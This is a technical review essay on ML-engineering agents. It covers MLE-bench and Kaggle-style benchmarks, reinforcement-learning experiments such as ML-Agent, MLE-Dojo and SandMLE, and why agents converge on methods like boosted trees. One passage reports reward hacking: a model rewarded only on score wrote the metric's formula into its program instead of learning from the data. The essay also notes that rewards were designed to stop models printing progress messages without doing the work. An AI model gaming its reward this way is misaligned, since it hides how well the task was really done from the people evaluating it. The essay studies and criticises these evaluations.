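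Both checks looked for knowledge of particular competitions, so they could not have detected the effect of long practice at competitions in general. Developers have since built such practice into their agents. *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent a library of tricks distilled from competition discussions, and one of the agent's standard moves is to apply a "competition strategy" to an existing solution. *MLExpert* (2026) trains the model itself on Kaggle-style tasks, after removing any that overlap with MLE-bench.

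### The argument that Kaggle resembles the job

If ML engineering mostly consists of Kaggle-style work, an agent that gets better at competitions is getting better at the job, so training on competitions need not be a defect. Chan and colleagues say their 75 tasks reflect core skills that engineers at leading AI developers use day to day. The MLE-Dojo page has a similar claim about its more than 200 Kaggle tasks, listing data processing, architecture search, tuning and debugging. These tasks are also offered for reinforcement learning.

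There is good reason to treat Kaggle competitions as a stand-in for machine learning engineering. Once a team has a dataset and a measure of success, its engineers spend their time on a loop: they think of a change, write the code, train a model, test it on held-out data and keep the change if the result improves. Kaggle entrants do the same. They also need many of the same supporting skills, such as handling large collections of images or audio, keeping a training run going for several hours, and finding out why a model performs badly.

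The problems are real. The organisers of the 75 competitions offered almost 2 million dollars in prizes, and the chemists behind champs-scalar-coupling wanted a tool for their own research. The winners' improvements also tend to be genuine. Sculley and colleagues cite research on Kaggle which found that public rankings predicted the rankings on hidden data remarkably well, even though entrants can see their public leaderboard scores during the contest and could fit their models to them.

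The argument also extends to work that does not look like a competition, because such work becomes one once somebody writes an evaluator. Li and colleagues applied Praxist to five engineering problems outside Kaggle, each with an automatic measure of success. In robot navigation, it cut the time spent processing camera images by about 72 per cent without loss of accuracy. In factory scheduling, it raised the average time saved over a simple rule from 1.38 to 3.38 per cent. If engineers can turn most of their problems into this form, practice on Kaggle-style tasks should be useful for most of their work.

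In 2024, Chan and colleagues drew the bolder conclusion that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended ML tasks. Agents now solve a large fraction of the benchmark, so researchers can test that prediction on tasks outside it.

### What competitions leave out

**Choosing the problem and the metric.** Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research may start without a clear problem statement, and that working out the dataset and the metric is part of the job. They excluded every competition that would have required an agent to do this. One of Praxist's case studies shows how much can depend on the choice of metric. Its controller for a fusion reactor did better overall than the existing controller at keeping the simulated plasma going, and it followed its targets more closely over the period when both controllers kept the plasma going.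 The existing controller did better on the benchmark's original metric and completed more runs. An engineer has to decide which of these results the reactor needs, whereas a fixed grading formula leaves the agent no such decision.

**Collecting and checking data.** In champs-scalar-coupling, the organisers supplied more than 4 million labelled examples. An engineer building the same tool from scratch would first have had to choose which molecules to include and find the computing time to label them.

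Competitions can even reward the wrong response to bad data. Sculley and colleagues describe SETI Breakthrough Listen, also one of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, a search for artificial signals in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so entrants could predict the labels from the file dates. They also mention medical images with a circle drawn around a suspicious patch of skin. Using such clues improves a competitor's place on the leaderboard, but a model that relies on the circle fails on new patients, whose photographs don't have one.

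MLE-bench doesn't test whether an agent can work in a large codebase. The agent starts from a folder of data and submits a table of predictions, and nobody has to read its program, combine it with other people's code or change it a year later. Chan and colleagues draw this contrast with ML-Bench, which tests whether agents can understand and use existing ML repositories.

**Deployment.** MLE-bench includes only competitions whose training and test data come from the same distribution. Sculley and colleagues call it a truism that models are hard to move into production because that condition often fails there. A decade earlier, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that the learning code is only a small part of a real ML system, and that the rest is the machinery around it, such as data collection, data checks, serving and monitoring.

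Some competition techniques are also less useful in production. The library in *AutoMLGen* recommends combining several models, and running a model on several altered copies of each input and merging the answers. Both multiply the computation needed for each prediction, which the medal rate does not measure. The library also recommends pseudo-labelling, in which a model trains on its own predictions for unlabelled data. An agent in a competition can use the test inputs for this because it receives them at the start, but a bank that wants to detect next month's fraud does not yet have next month's transactions.

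An engineer has to decide whether an improvement justifies more work, but an agent that trains only on medals or scores gets no practice in stopping when a model is good enough. In the cactus competition, a score difference of 0.00004 separates gold from no medal, although no user of the model would notice it. In other competitions, a medal-winning model may be too inaccurate to use, because the medal thresholds depend on what other entrants achieved.

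### How far the argument holds

Defenders of the benchmark can reply that an agent need not do the whole job. A person can choose the problem, assemble the data and set the metric, then leave the repeated building and testing to the agent. Chan and colleagues make a modest version of this argument, saying that MLE-bench still covers many core skills, including preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and debugging.

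The reply is convincing for the loop itself. An agent that wins medals in 70 per cent of varied competitions can probably build a good model from a prepared dataset. The contamination results are a reason for some caution even here, because no model has trained on winners' discussions of a company's own dataset.

How much this is worth to an employer depends on how engineers divide their time. Suppose the loop takes up a share f of an engineer's week, and an agent does all of it instantly and without mistakes. The engineer can then complete at most 1/(1 − f) times as much work as before. That is 1.4 times as much if f is 0.3 and 3.3 times if f is 0.7, though the medal rate is the same in both cases. Once agents make model-building faster, engineers may also spend more of their week choosing problems and checking data.

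The available evidence gives little support to the idea that skill at competitions carries over to the rest of machine learning engineering, even for tasks that keep the competition format. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested AIDE and two newer scaffolds, with models such as GPT-5, on 20 challenges from medical imaging competitions, which require long training runs and specialised handling of large scans. One of the newer scaffolds, R&D-Agent, had won medals in 35 per cent of MLE-bench competitions with GPT-5. Most of the submissions in *ReX-MLE* ranked in the 0th percentile, level with the weakest human entries, and the causes included missing medical knowledge and poor engineering. Later agents may do better, but this result shows that an agent can have a respectable medal rate on MLE-bench and still fail almost completely at competitions in a specialised field.

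Chen and colleagues found more encouraging evidence when they also ran Pro² Agent on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to choose training data and a method to turn a raw language model into a useful one. It averaged 30.7 points, more than Claude Code with Opus 4.7, although it had 24 hours per task and Claude Code had 10 hours on a faster chip. Chen and colleagues conclude that their agent can do more than optimise competition code. The developers' official versions of the same language models averaged 51.1 points. So some of the ability carries over to a different engineering task, but an agent close to the top of MLE-bench is still well short of professional teams on PostTrainBench. This task also sets fixed benchmarks as the goal, so it can't show whether the agent would have chosen the right goal.

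## Reinforcement learning on Kaggle tasks: what carried over to other tasks

An agent's medal rate does not show how its language model acquired the skill. To measure the effect of practice on Kaggle-style tasks, researchers have to train a model on some tasks, then compare it with the untrained version on others. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare small open-weight models before and after such training. In one, researchers trained and tested the agents on the same competitions. In another, they tested the agents on different competitions with the same set-up. In the most recent, they trained the agents on small synthetic tasks and tested them on real competitions.

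### A separate model for each competition

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, which first appeared in September 2025, describes the experiment with the closest match between training and test. Its three researchers picked 12 MLE-bench competitions in which Qwen2.5-3B could already sometimes produce a valid submission. They trained a separate copy of the model on each competition until its reward stopped rising, which produced 12 specialized models and no general agent. In each attempt, the model wrote a short plan and a program, and the MLE-bench grader scored the program's predictions.

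Two problems came up that any training on ML tasks has to solve. One is that programs take different amounts of time to run. Many attempts run in parallel, and the learner updates the model whenever enough of them have finished, so fast programs reach it more often than slow ones. If the model writes program x with probability π(x) and the program runs for Δt seconds, then in a period of T seconds the learner receives about

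n = π(x) · T / Δt

copies of it. In the competition on requests for free pizza, a simple logistic regression ran in under a second, while one of the better solutions took 115 seconds. If the model wrote both equally often, the learner would see the simple program more than 100 times as often. Ordinary training did settle on the simple program, which scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65.

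The researchers correct this by multiplying each update by the program's running time. The Δt then cancels, so a program's influence depends only on how often the model writes it and how well it performs. They also divide by the average running time in the batch to keep the updates from getting too large. With this change, the model found slower but better methods, such as gradient boosting, and its best solutions improved by 3.85 per cent on average.

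The other problem is that a program that fails at its last line earns no more than one that cannot load the data. To give partial credit, a second copy of Qwen2.5-3B inserts up to seven print statements into the program, such as "loaded data" and "trained model". This copy's weights stay fixed because a model in training could learn to print the statements without doing the work. A program that crashes earns −10 plus 0.1 for each statement it reaches, so at most −9.3. A valid submission earns its actual score, which usually lies between −1 and 1, so printing the right words is never worth as much as solving the task. Partial credit improved the best solutions by about 22 per cent on average.

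It also addresses a shortcut the researchers observed. In one competition, entrants had to find the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment. When the score was its only reward, the model wrote the metric's formula into its program and used the formula to search each test tweet for a phrase, without any machine learning.

The paper reports eight wins, but the published scores support only seven, because Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.939 in one tabular competition and the trained model scored 0.913. The paper also reports that the trained models outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AIDE scaffold by an average of 22 per cent.

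The comparison also gives the trained models an advantage. Their rewards came from the same grader that later scored them, and the reported result is the best of 128 final attempts according to that grader, whereas AIDE has to choose its submission without seeing test scores. When the researchers sampled only 8 attempts from the model trained on the pizza task, its best score dropped from 0.663 to 0.621, slightly below Claude's 0.627.

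Even a fair comparison would not be evidence of general skill, because a model that has learned to choose good features for any text dataset can earn the same score as one that has learned to write a single good program for the pizza data. Training on a single competition does not favour the general skill. The procedure works like a search for a good program that stores its result in the model's weights. That can be very useful to a company that faces the same prediction problem every month, and *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* presents it as a way to use computing power well on a given task. The paper's first version leaves generalisation to new tasks for future research.

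Running each of the 12 specialists on the other 11 competitions would test whether their skills carry over. This would give 132 pairings and require no further training. If the pizza specialist also beat the untrained model at detecting insults in online comments, it would have learned something about text classification that applies beyond one dataset.

### Nine training tasks and ten held-out competitions

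In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, on nine tasks and tested it on ten others. Five of the training tasks came from MLE-bench and four from MLAgentBench, an older collection of ML tasks. The held-out tasks were all MLE-bench competitions. The researchers chose simpler tasks for training, because these run faster, and more complex ones for testing.

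The researchers first trained the model to imitate 10,000 recorded attempts by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They varied the attempts by starting each one with one to three ideas from a diverse pool, such as changing the optimiser. They then applied reinforcement learning only to single steps. The model was given an unfinished attempt from the recordings, took one action and received a reward for it. This saved the hours it would take to run whole attempts.

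An action earned −1 if it was invalid or caused an error. It earned 0 if it was valid but changed no code, or if the run hit an outside limit such as the available memory. A successful change to the code earned

(m_new − m_old) / (m_best − m_init)

where m_old and m_new are the scores before and after the change, m_init is the score of the script the agent started from, and m_best is the best human score. If the starting script has an accuracy of 0.60 and the best human 0.90, a change that raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.76 earns 0.2.

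The test used the same set-up, in which the agent got a working script and had to improve it. The researchers recorded the percentage change from the script's score, averaged over eight attempts. The table compares these gains with those of the untrained model in the same scaffold. Liu and colleagues report results for three of the nine training tasks.

| Task | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
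| **Used in training** | | |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 1.37 | 33.80 |
| House prices | 0.23 | 6.77 |
| English learners' essays | 1.39 | 13.47 |
| *Average of 3* | 1.00 | 18.01 |
| **Held out** | | |
| Whale identification | 12.25 | 72.89 |
| Cleaning scanned documents | 2.10 | 52.38 |
| Leaf classification | 2.52 | 13.87 |
| Patent phrases | 3.75 | 12.96 |
| Automated essay scoring | 1.23 | 1.91 |
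| Author identification | −0.46 | 1.76 |
| Insult detection | 0.51 | 1.74 |
| Telling icebergs from ships | −6.32 | 1.41 |
| Tabular playground | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Toxic comments | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| *Average of 10* | 1.56 | 15.91 |

On most held-out tasks, the agent gained much less than the average. It gained an average of 18 per cent on the three trained tasks and 16 per cent on the ten held-out ones, but the whale and document competitions account for 79 per cent of the held-out total, and the average gain on the other eight is 4.2 per cent. The median gain is 13.5 per cent on the trained tasks and 1.8 per cent on the held-out ones.

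The trained model did better than the untrained one on all ten held-out tasks, which is the better evidence of transfer. If training had made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. Several of the leads are tiny, though, and smaller than the variation between attempts. So the agent seems to have learned something that helps on new competitions, but only a little on most of them.

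### Why percentage gains do not average well

A percentage gain depends on the metric as well as the improvement. Raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 is a gain of 5.6 per cent, but the same improvement measured as an error rate, from 0.10 to 0.05, is a gain of 50 per cent.

The percentage improvement also depends on the starting score. The whale competition gives credit for placing the right whale among five guesses, so a weak script can start close to zero, and even a modest improvement is then a large percentage. The toxic comment competition uses the same ranking metric as the cactus competition, with a maximum score of 1, so a script that already scores 0.98 can improve by at most about 2 per cent.

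An error can fall by at most 100 per cent but can rise without limit, so one very bad attempt can also outweigh many good ones in an average. Gemini 2.5 Pro in AIDE averaged a loss of 84 per cent on leaf classification, and the spread between its attempts was far larger.

The 22 per cent lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* has the same weakness, because equally good models would have had a different lead with a different mix of metrics. On the four competitions with error measures, the trained models' errors were about 48 per cent lower than Claude's on average. On the seven others for which Claude has a score, they scored only about 10 per cent higher.

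Liu and colleagues report the gains as plain percentages, although their reward uses a better scale. It divides each improvement by the distance between the starting script and the best human score, which makes tasks more comparable. Competition results also allow a comparison by the share of human entrants an agent beats.

### When practice made other tasks worse

The most informative results in *ML-Agent* come from leaving out parts of the training. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to the standard instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, the agent's scores rose by about 13 per cent on the trained tasks and fell by about 12 per cent on the held-out ones.

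| Training | Trained tasks (%) | Held-out tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 18.01 | 15.91 |
| Reinforcement learning on whole attempts | 10.71 | 2.86 |
| Without the special reward | 9.77 | −1.65 |
| No imitation stage, from the instruction model | about 13 | about −12 |

All three reduced versions gained roughly 10 per cent or more on the tasks they were trained on, and little or nothing on the others. A developer who looked only at the trained tasks would have considered each a moderate success. These figures are also averages of percentages, so the size of the differences is uncertain. The whale competition alone accounts for 7 points of the full method's held-out average.

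The gain on held-out tasks also grew with the number of training tasks. It was close to zero after imitation alone, then about 3 per cent after reinforcement learning on three tasks, 6 per cent on six and 16 per cent on nine. This fits the idea that varied tasks make narrow tricks less useful, because a trick that works in one competition fails in the next. The results also show that the agent's gains did not come only from copying GPT-4o-mini.

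The held-out tasks came from different competitions than the training tasks, but still resembled them in their starting scripts. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write a simple script for any task that lacked one, which included every held-out task. These scripts may share obvious weaknesses, such as training for too short a time. An agent that had learned to fix these weaknesses would improve on all ten competitions without being much better at starting a project from an empty folder.

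### A larger collection for training

Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, offer far more tasks than the nine in *ML-Agent*. Their collection of over 200 Kaggle competitions has 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. The reward avoids the problem of mixed percentages by comparing the agent with the people who entered:

s = 1 − p/N

Here p is the rank the agent's submission would have had among N entries. A submission that would have placed 150th of 2,000 earns 0.925. The final reward, called the HumanRank score, is the average of s on the public and private leaderboards. Unlike a medal, it rewards an agent for moving from 1,500th place to 1,200th.

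The main experiments in *MLE-Dojo* compare eight existing language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest HumanRank score in each of the four groups of tasks, with 62 per cent on MLE-bench Lite and 38 to 43 per cent on the other three. Qiang and colleagues did not train an agent for these experiments, so their results contain no evidence about transfer.

The collection includes 68 competitions from MLE-bench, but its evaluation set holds only 50 tasks, so at least 18 of those competitions lie outside it. A developer who trains on the standard 150 tasks and then reports a score on the full MLE-bench will probably be testing partly on competitions the agent has practised. Removing the overlap first, as *AceGRPO* did, avoids this.

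### Small synthetic tasks made from real competitions

Real competitions are slow to train on because their datasets are large. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta found in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (April 2026) that programs for a set of MLE-bench competitions took 196 seconds to run on average. Their system, SandMLE, generates imitation competitions with 50 to 200 data samples each, which cuts the average run time to 14 seconds.

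SandMLE uses language models in four roles to turn a real "seed" competition into a new task. The first describes the seed's structure without its subject, moves it to another industry, adds a difficulty such as noise, and specifies a hidden rule that determines the correct answers. The second writes a program that generates the data, applies the rule and runs simple baseline models to set thresholds for gold, silver, bronze and the median. The third writes the grader, and the fourth writes a task description modelled on the seed's.

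SandMLE turned one seed task, identifying animal species in photographs, into a task on road damage seen from a moving vehicle, with 147 artificial images and motion blur that gets worse from frame to frame. The system started with 1,200 such ideas and discarded tasks whose programs failed or whose thresholds were in the wrong order. It used 848 of the remaining 912 tasks for training and 64 for validation.

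Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, using the GRPO method. The reward has a maximum of 1:

| What the agent achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in the required format | up to 0.1 |
| A valid submission file | 0.3 |
| Score above the median threshold | 0.1 |
| Score above the bronze threshold | 0.2 |
| Score above the silver threshold | 0.2 |
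| Score above the gold threshold | 0.1 |

The performance steps have the same names and order as the results MLE-bench reports, so the agent trained quite directly for the medal rate.

The 60 seed competitions do not overlap with the main test, MLE-bench Lite, which contains only the easy competitions from MLE-bench. The seeds are all of the benchmark's medium and hard competitions plus its development set, so the agent trained on imitations of other competitions from the same benchmark. The second test may overlap with the seeds. It uses 62 competitions from MLE-Dojo, whose pool includes many from MLE-bench, and Zhou and colleagues do not state whether any of the 62 were also seeds.

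The next table gives the medal rates on MLE-bench Lite. Training used ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions. The models had not trained in AIDE or AIRA, which are more elaborate scaffolds that search through many programs.

| Model | Scaffold | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) | Extra medals out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ReAct | 13.6 | 22.7 | 2 |
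| Qwen3-14B | ReAct | 18.2 | 22.7 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | ReAct | 13.6 | 27.3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIDE | 27.3 | 31.8 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIRA | 9.1 | 22.7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIDE | 13.6 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIRA | 18.2 | 27.3 | 2 |

The paper describes the result for the 30B model in ReAct as a relative improvement of 100.7 per cent, which amounts to three more medals. No single row would be convincing alone, but training helped in six of the seven comparisons and never reduced the number of medals. The comparisons are not independent, since they use the same 22 competitions and several share a trained model.

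Imitation did less well than reinforcement learning. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on 60 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the seed competitions, the 8B and 14B models won no extra medals in ReAct. For the 30B model, the paper's text gives a medal rate of 13.6 per cent after imitation, but its results table gives 22.7. The claimed 20.3 per cent advantage for reinforcement learning matches only the higher figure, which would mean that reinforcement learning beat imitation by one medal.

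The ReAct results also may not be directly comparable with other MLE-bench scores. Under the published prompt, the agent is supposed to grade its submission with a scoring tool and keep improving it until the score is good enough. Agents get no such feedback in an ordinary MLE-bench run, and Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the tool was available during the test. The untrained models would have had the same help, so this uncertainty matters less for the gains from training.

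### Better predictions or more valid files

The MLE-Dojo results help show what the agents learned, because Zhou and colleagues report both the HumanRank score and the share of valid submissions. If invalid submissions count as zero, dividing the score by that share gives the average score of the valid submissions. The last column shows this average. MLE-Agent is the simple scaffold that comes with MLE-Dojo.

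| Model and scaffold | Valid submissions (%) | HumanRank score | Score per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, MLE-Agent | 27.4 → 40.3 | 9.6 → 12.6 | 35 → 31 |
| 30B, MLE-Agent | 71.0 → 83.9 | 29.1 → 38.6 | 41 → 46 |
| 14B, AIDE | 74.2 → 75.8 | 37.7 → 37.9 | 51 → 50 |
| 30B, AIDE | 59.7 → 77.4 | 26.0 → 28.7 | 44 → 37 |

In three of the four comparisons, the whole gain came from more valid submissions, and their average quality fell, slightly in some cases and clearly in others. Only the 30B model in MLE-Agent also improved in quality. The calculation is a little unfair to the trained models, because the competitions in which they produced a valid submission only after training may be the harder ones.

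Producing a valid file is a basic engineering skill. An agent is useless without it, but other coding practice might teach it just as well. The skill also matters less in a scaffold that already handles retries and file formats. The 14B model gained almost nothing in AIDE, where its untrained version already beat 38 per cent of human entrants.

One result supports a more favourable reading. In training, the agents worked with at most 200 samples and had 90 seconds to run each program. In the MLE-bench test, they worked with real datasets and could run a program for four hours. What they learned carried over to a much larger scale, and it can't have been memory of particular datasets, because the training data were artificial.

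When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only the right format and a gold-level score, the three models ended with the same medal rates in ReAct as their untrained versions. So practice on these tasks did not help by itself. Perhaps gold was too rare to learn from and the agents needed rewards for smaller steps, or perhaps much of the benefit came from learning to produce valid files and win lower medals. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

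No experiment described so far includes a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, so the gains could come from general practice as an agent, such as running code, reading errors and finishing on time. All the test competitions were also public before the training began, so the base model may have read about them. The untrained version has the same knowledge, but training may have made the model better at using it.

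### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would start with one open-weight model and compare four versions of it:

| Version | Training tasks | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | None |
| Kaggle | Kaggle-style tasks | A valid file and a good score |
| File only | The same Kaggle-style tasks | A valid file |
| Coding | Bug fixes and new features in ordinary software | Working code that passes hidden tests |

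The file-only version would show how much of the gain comes from learning to submit predictions in the right format. Its training signal would fade once every attempt produced a valid file, so any lasting lead the Kaggle version had would have to come from better modelling.

The Kaggle and coding versions need equal training, so the evaluator would give both the same number of attempts, updates and generated tokens, and would choose Kaggle and coding tasks that the model solves about equally often before this training. Matching machine hours instead would give the coding version many more attempts, because ML programs take longer to run. The coding tasks must not involve training models, or the coding version, which serves as the control, would get some of the practice whose effect the experiment measures.

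Each version would then take four kinds of tests:

- **Older Kaggle competitions that were not in training.** These connect the results to earlier experiments.
- **Fresh competitions.** The evaluator would fix the weights and the scaffold, publish a digital fingerprint of both, and enter only competitions that open afterwards. Nobody could have trained on their solutions or chosen the best checkpoint with their scores.
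- **Unlike ML work.** One task could be a training run that fails because of a planted bug. In another, the dataset could contain a clue that won't exist when the model is in use, and the agent would have to notice it. A third could ask the agent to find out why users are unhappy with a model, without naming a metric. Hidden checks or engineers who don't know which version did the work would grade the results.
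- **Ordinary software tasks.** If the coding version does not beat the untrained one here, its training failed and it is no use as a control.

The main result for each kind of test is the Kaggle version's score minus the coding version's score. If the Kaggle version leads on older competitions but not on fresh ones, its advantage probably depends on familiar competitions. If it leads on fresh competitions but not on work unlike competitions, it has learned to do competitions. If it also leads on work unlike competitions, that would be good evidence that Kaggle practice builds broader ML skill. If the two versions tie everywhere and both beat the untrained model, reinforcement learning on any kind of coding would have done as well.

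The evaluator should run all of this in two scaffolds, one simple and one like AIDE. If a gain appears only in the simple scaffold, a developer may be able to get it from better software around the model.

Medals would be too crude a measure. If one version won medals in 30 per cent of competitions and another in 40 per cent, and their results were independent, it would take about 350 competitions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 22 competitions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 28 percentage points either way.

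The share of human entrants beaten gives more information, especially when both versions enter the same competitions. If the difference between the two versions varied by 20 points from one competition to the next, 32 competitions would be enough to detect an average lead of 10 points with the same reliability. Detecting a lead of 5 points would require about 126. Training also involves chance, so the evaluator should train each version at least three times from the same starting model.

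Three trained versions with three training runs each, plus the untrained model, make ten models. Testing each model once on 32 fresh competitions in each of two scaffolds, with 24 hours on one graphics processor per attempt, would take 15,360 processor hours. That is about one and a half times what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for fine-tuning in their exam study, and it doesn't include training the agents or paying engineers to grade the work on dissimilar tasks.

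## Why machine learning agents keep choosing the same few methods

An agent can win more medals by getting better at matching methods to problems or at applying one routine that usually works. Kaggle entrants have a well-known routine. For tables, they use gradient-boosted trees, which are hundreds of small decision trees trained in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. For images, they adapt a neural network already trained on a large image collection. They then average the predictions of several models. An agent that had learned only this routine could do well on held-out competitions and still be of little help with a problem that needs a different method.

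### How often agents use the stock methods

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, analysed 11,000 attempts at the 75 MLE-bench competitions. When OpenAI's o3 ran in AIDE on MLE-bench Lite, 70 per cent of its first drafts used boosted trees or convolutional networks, a standard type of image network. Two models, LightGBM for boosted trees and EfficientNet for images, made up 43 per cent of the models it planned to train.

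Counts from 2026 are similar. In *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which gives agents medical tasks, boosted trees appear in 76 to 89 per cent of valid experiments, depending on the agent. In *Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), language models revised a program for 200 rounds on each MLE-bench Lite competition. Of the 44 final programs by the two larger models, 75 per cent used boosted trees, although most of these competitions involve pictures, text or sound. This figure probably overstates the preference for boosted trees, because all the programs ran on a laptop without a graphics processor, where image networks are slow to train.

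Agents differ more in how often they average at the end. In *Auto-MD-bench*, three agents averaged over repeated training runs or data splits in 62 to 89 per cent of experiments, and a fourth did so in 31 per cent. *1GC-7RC* (2026) examined 245 runs by seven agents on seven research tasks and found that only Codex with GPT-5.5 regularly blended different kinds of models.

### Reducing the variety of ideas on purpose

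Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of an agent's first drafts, up to five per task, that use architecture i. Three drafts with boosted trees and two with an image network give an entropy of 0.97 bits, and five different architectures give 2.32. The study appears to pool the drafts from all tasks, which can make an agent look more varied than it is on any one task. If half the tasks used tables and half used pictures, an agent that always chose boosted trees for tables and an image network for pictures would score 1 bit, even though it never tried a second architecture on any task. The study therefore also counts the different architectures within each task. The three stronger language models averaged 3.5 architectures in their first five drafts, and the three weaker ones averaged 2.8.

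Stronger models may know more methods and also write better code, so this correlation does not show that variety leads to more medals. To test whether it does, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran the DeepSeek R1 model on MLE-bench Lite in two versions of the AIRA scaffold, ten times each. They compared the normal prompts, which call for different ideas and for more complex ones in later drafts, with altered prompts that call for similar ideas. With the altered prompts, the share of tasks on which the agents tried at most two architectures rose from 40 to 70 per cent, and the medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in one version and 8.4 in the other. Across the 22 competitions, that is a loss of between one and a half and two medals.

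About half of the loss came from two competitions on text normalisation, which means writing out numbers and dates as people would say them. The low-variety agents kept trying to train a language model called T5 and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to use. The remaining loss is about 4 points, or less than one medal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents should not rely on a single idea, because they may not get the code for it to work, but weaker evidence that original ideas win medals.

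Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* that originality alone did not help. For each of ten MLE-bench competitions, they compared agents' solutions with hundreds or thousands of public notebooks and had a language model rate their novelty from 0 to 4. GPT-5 in AIDE averaged 1.42, almost double the 0.74 for human notebooks that reached gold level, but only 17 of its 80 runs won a medal.

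This is evidence against the view that agents merely copy Kaggle solutions. The human figure may be low, though, because people submitted those notebooks after the competitions closed, when they could read the winners' solutions. A judge may also rate a program as novel because it combines standard models in an unusual way, which a count of model types can miss.

### MLGym: tuning and new ideas

*The MLGym Framework* (2025), by Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, presents a benchmark of 13 research tasks that go beyond Kaggle-style prediction. The tasks include image captioning, a logic problem, simple video games and the Prisoner's Dilemma, according to *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which uses the same benchmark. The benchmark supplies a baseline, and the agent tries to improve on it. *The MLGym Framework* found that the leading models of the time usually did so by choosing better hyperparameters,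 which are settings such as the learning rate. They did not come up with new hypotheses, algorithms or architectures.

That result dates from February 2025, when o1-preview was the best model tested, so it is weak evidence about current agents. Agents scored on beating a baseline also have little reason to try riskier methods if tuning is enough to beat it.

Bhushan and colleagues saw a similar drift towards tuning within single runs. Early in runs of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, about 75 per cent of the reasoning they classified concerned fundamentally different approaches. By the end, this share had fallen to about 25 per cent, while tuning had risen from about 15 to over 50 per cent. In one GPT-5 run on cassava plant diseases, the agent found an unusual approach by its fourth program, then kept refining it and got the same accuracy six times in a row. Human competitors also moved from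 exploring to refining, but more slowly.

In *Auto-MD-bench*, however, all four agents did less tuning later in the search, and two of them often changed how they combined models instead. *ResearchGym* tests more directly whether agents can come up with new ideas. It withholds the methods proposed in five published papers and asks agents to devise their own and beat the earlier baselines. An agent running GPT-5 could do much more than it did reliably.

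### Three possible causes

Agents may have learned to prefer certain methods from public write-ups in their pretraining data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) analysed 4,419 solution write-ups and found EfficientNet and LightGBM among the most frequently mentioned techniques. These are also o3's two most common choices in AIDE. This match does not prove imitation, since people and agents may both choose these models because they work. The write-ups also describe a wide and growing range of techniques, so a model trained on them has been exposed to many alternatives.

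Arbitrary choices give clearer evidence of imitation. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 public submissions to 285 Kaggle competitions. Many programs set a random seed, a number that makes their random choices repeatable, and programmers generally treat its value as unimportant. When ChatGPT came out, about 42 per cent of the submissions with a seed used the number 42, a joke from a comic novel. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent did. Better results can hardly explain the increase, so AI assistants have probably spread a habit they learned from public code.

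Burtch found no such convergence in the overall approach or the choice of machine learning algorithm. He suggests that people still choose the algorithm and leave the details to the assistant. An autonomous agent also has to choose the algorithm, so his result offers little reassurance that agents won't converge.

**Reinforcement learning that narrows the range of answers.** Suppose that on some kind of task boosted trees earn an average reward of 0.6 and another method earns 0.5. Training that only maximises the average reward would eventually make the model choose boosted trees every time. Many training procedures also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and in that case the best policy is

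π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

where π₀(a) is the original probability of choosing method a, r(a) is its average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, the difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of boosted trees by e², or about 7.4. A model that used to choose each method half the time would now choose boosted trees 88 per cent of the time.

That is reasonable for an agent with one attempt. An agent that can try 20 programs would do better to test both methods, since the less common one may outperform the other on some tasks.

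Audran-Reiss and colleagues cite earlier research on how training from human feedback reduces the variety of a model's text, but that is only indirect evidence about how a model chooses ML methods. Training does not have to narrow a model. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained to propose research ideas covered about 1.4 more research categories, out of seven, than its untrained version. Whether training narrows a model probably depends on what it rewards. In the pizza-request experiment, which covered a single ML task, ordinary training narrowed the model to a simple method because that method ran faster.

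Scaffolds that favour early scores can narrow an agent's choice of methods. When Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran o3 in the AIDE scaffold, two specific models made up 43 per cent of its plans. In a version of the AIRA scaffold, it took nine to make up that share. The language model's weights were the same, so neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning can explain the difference.

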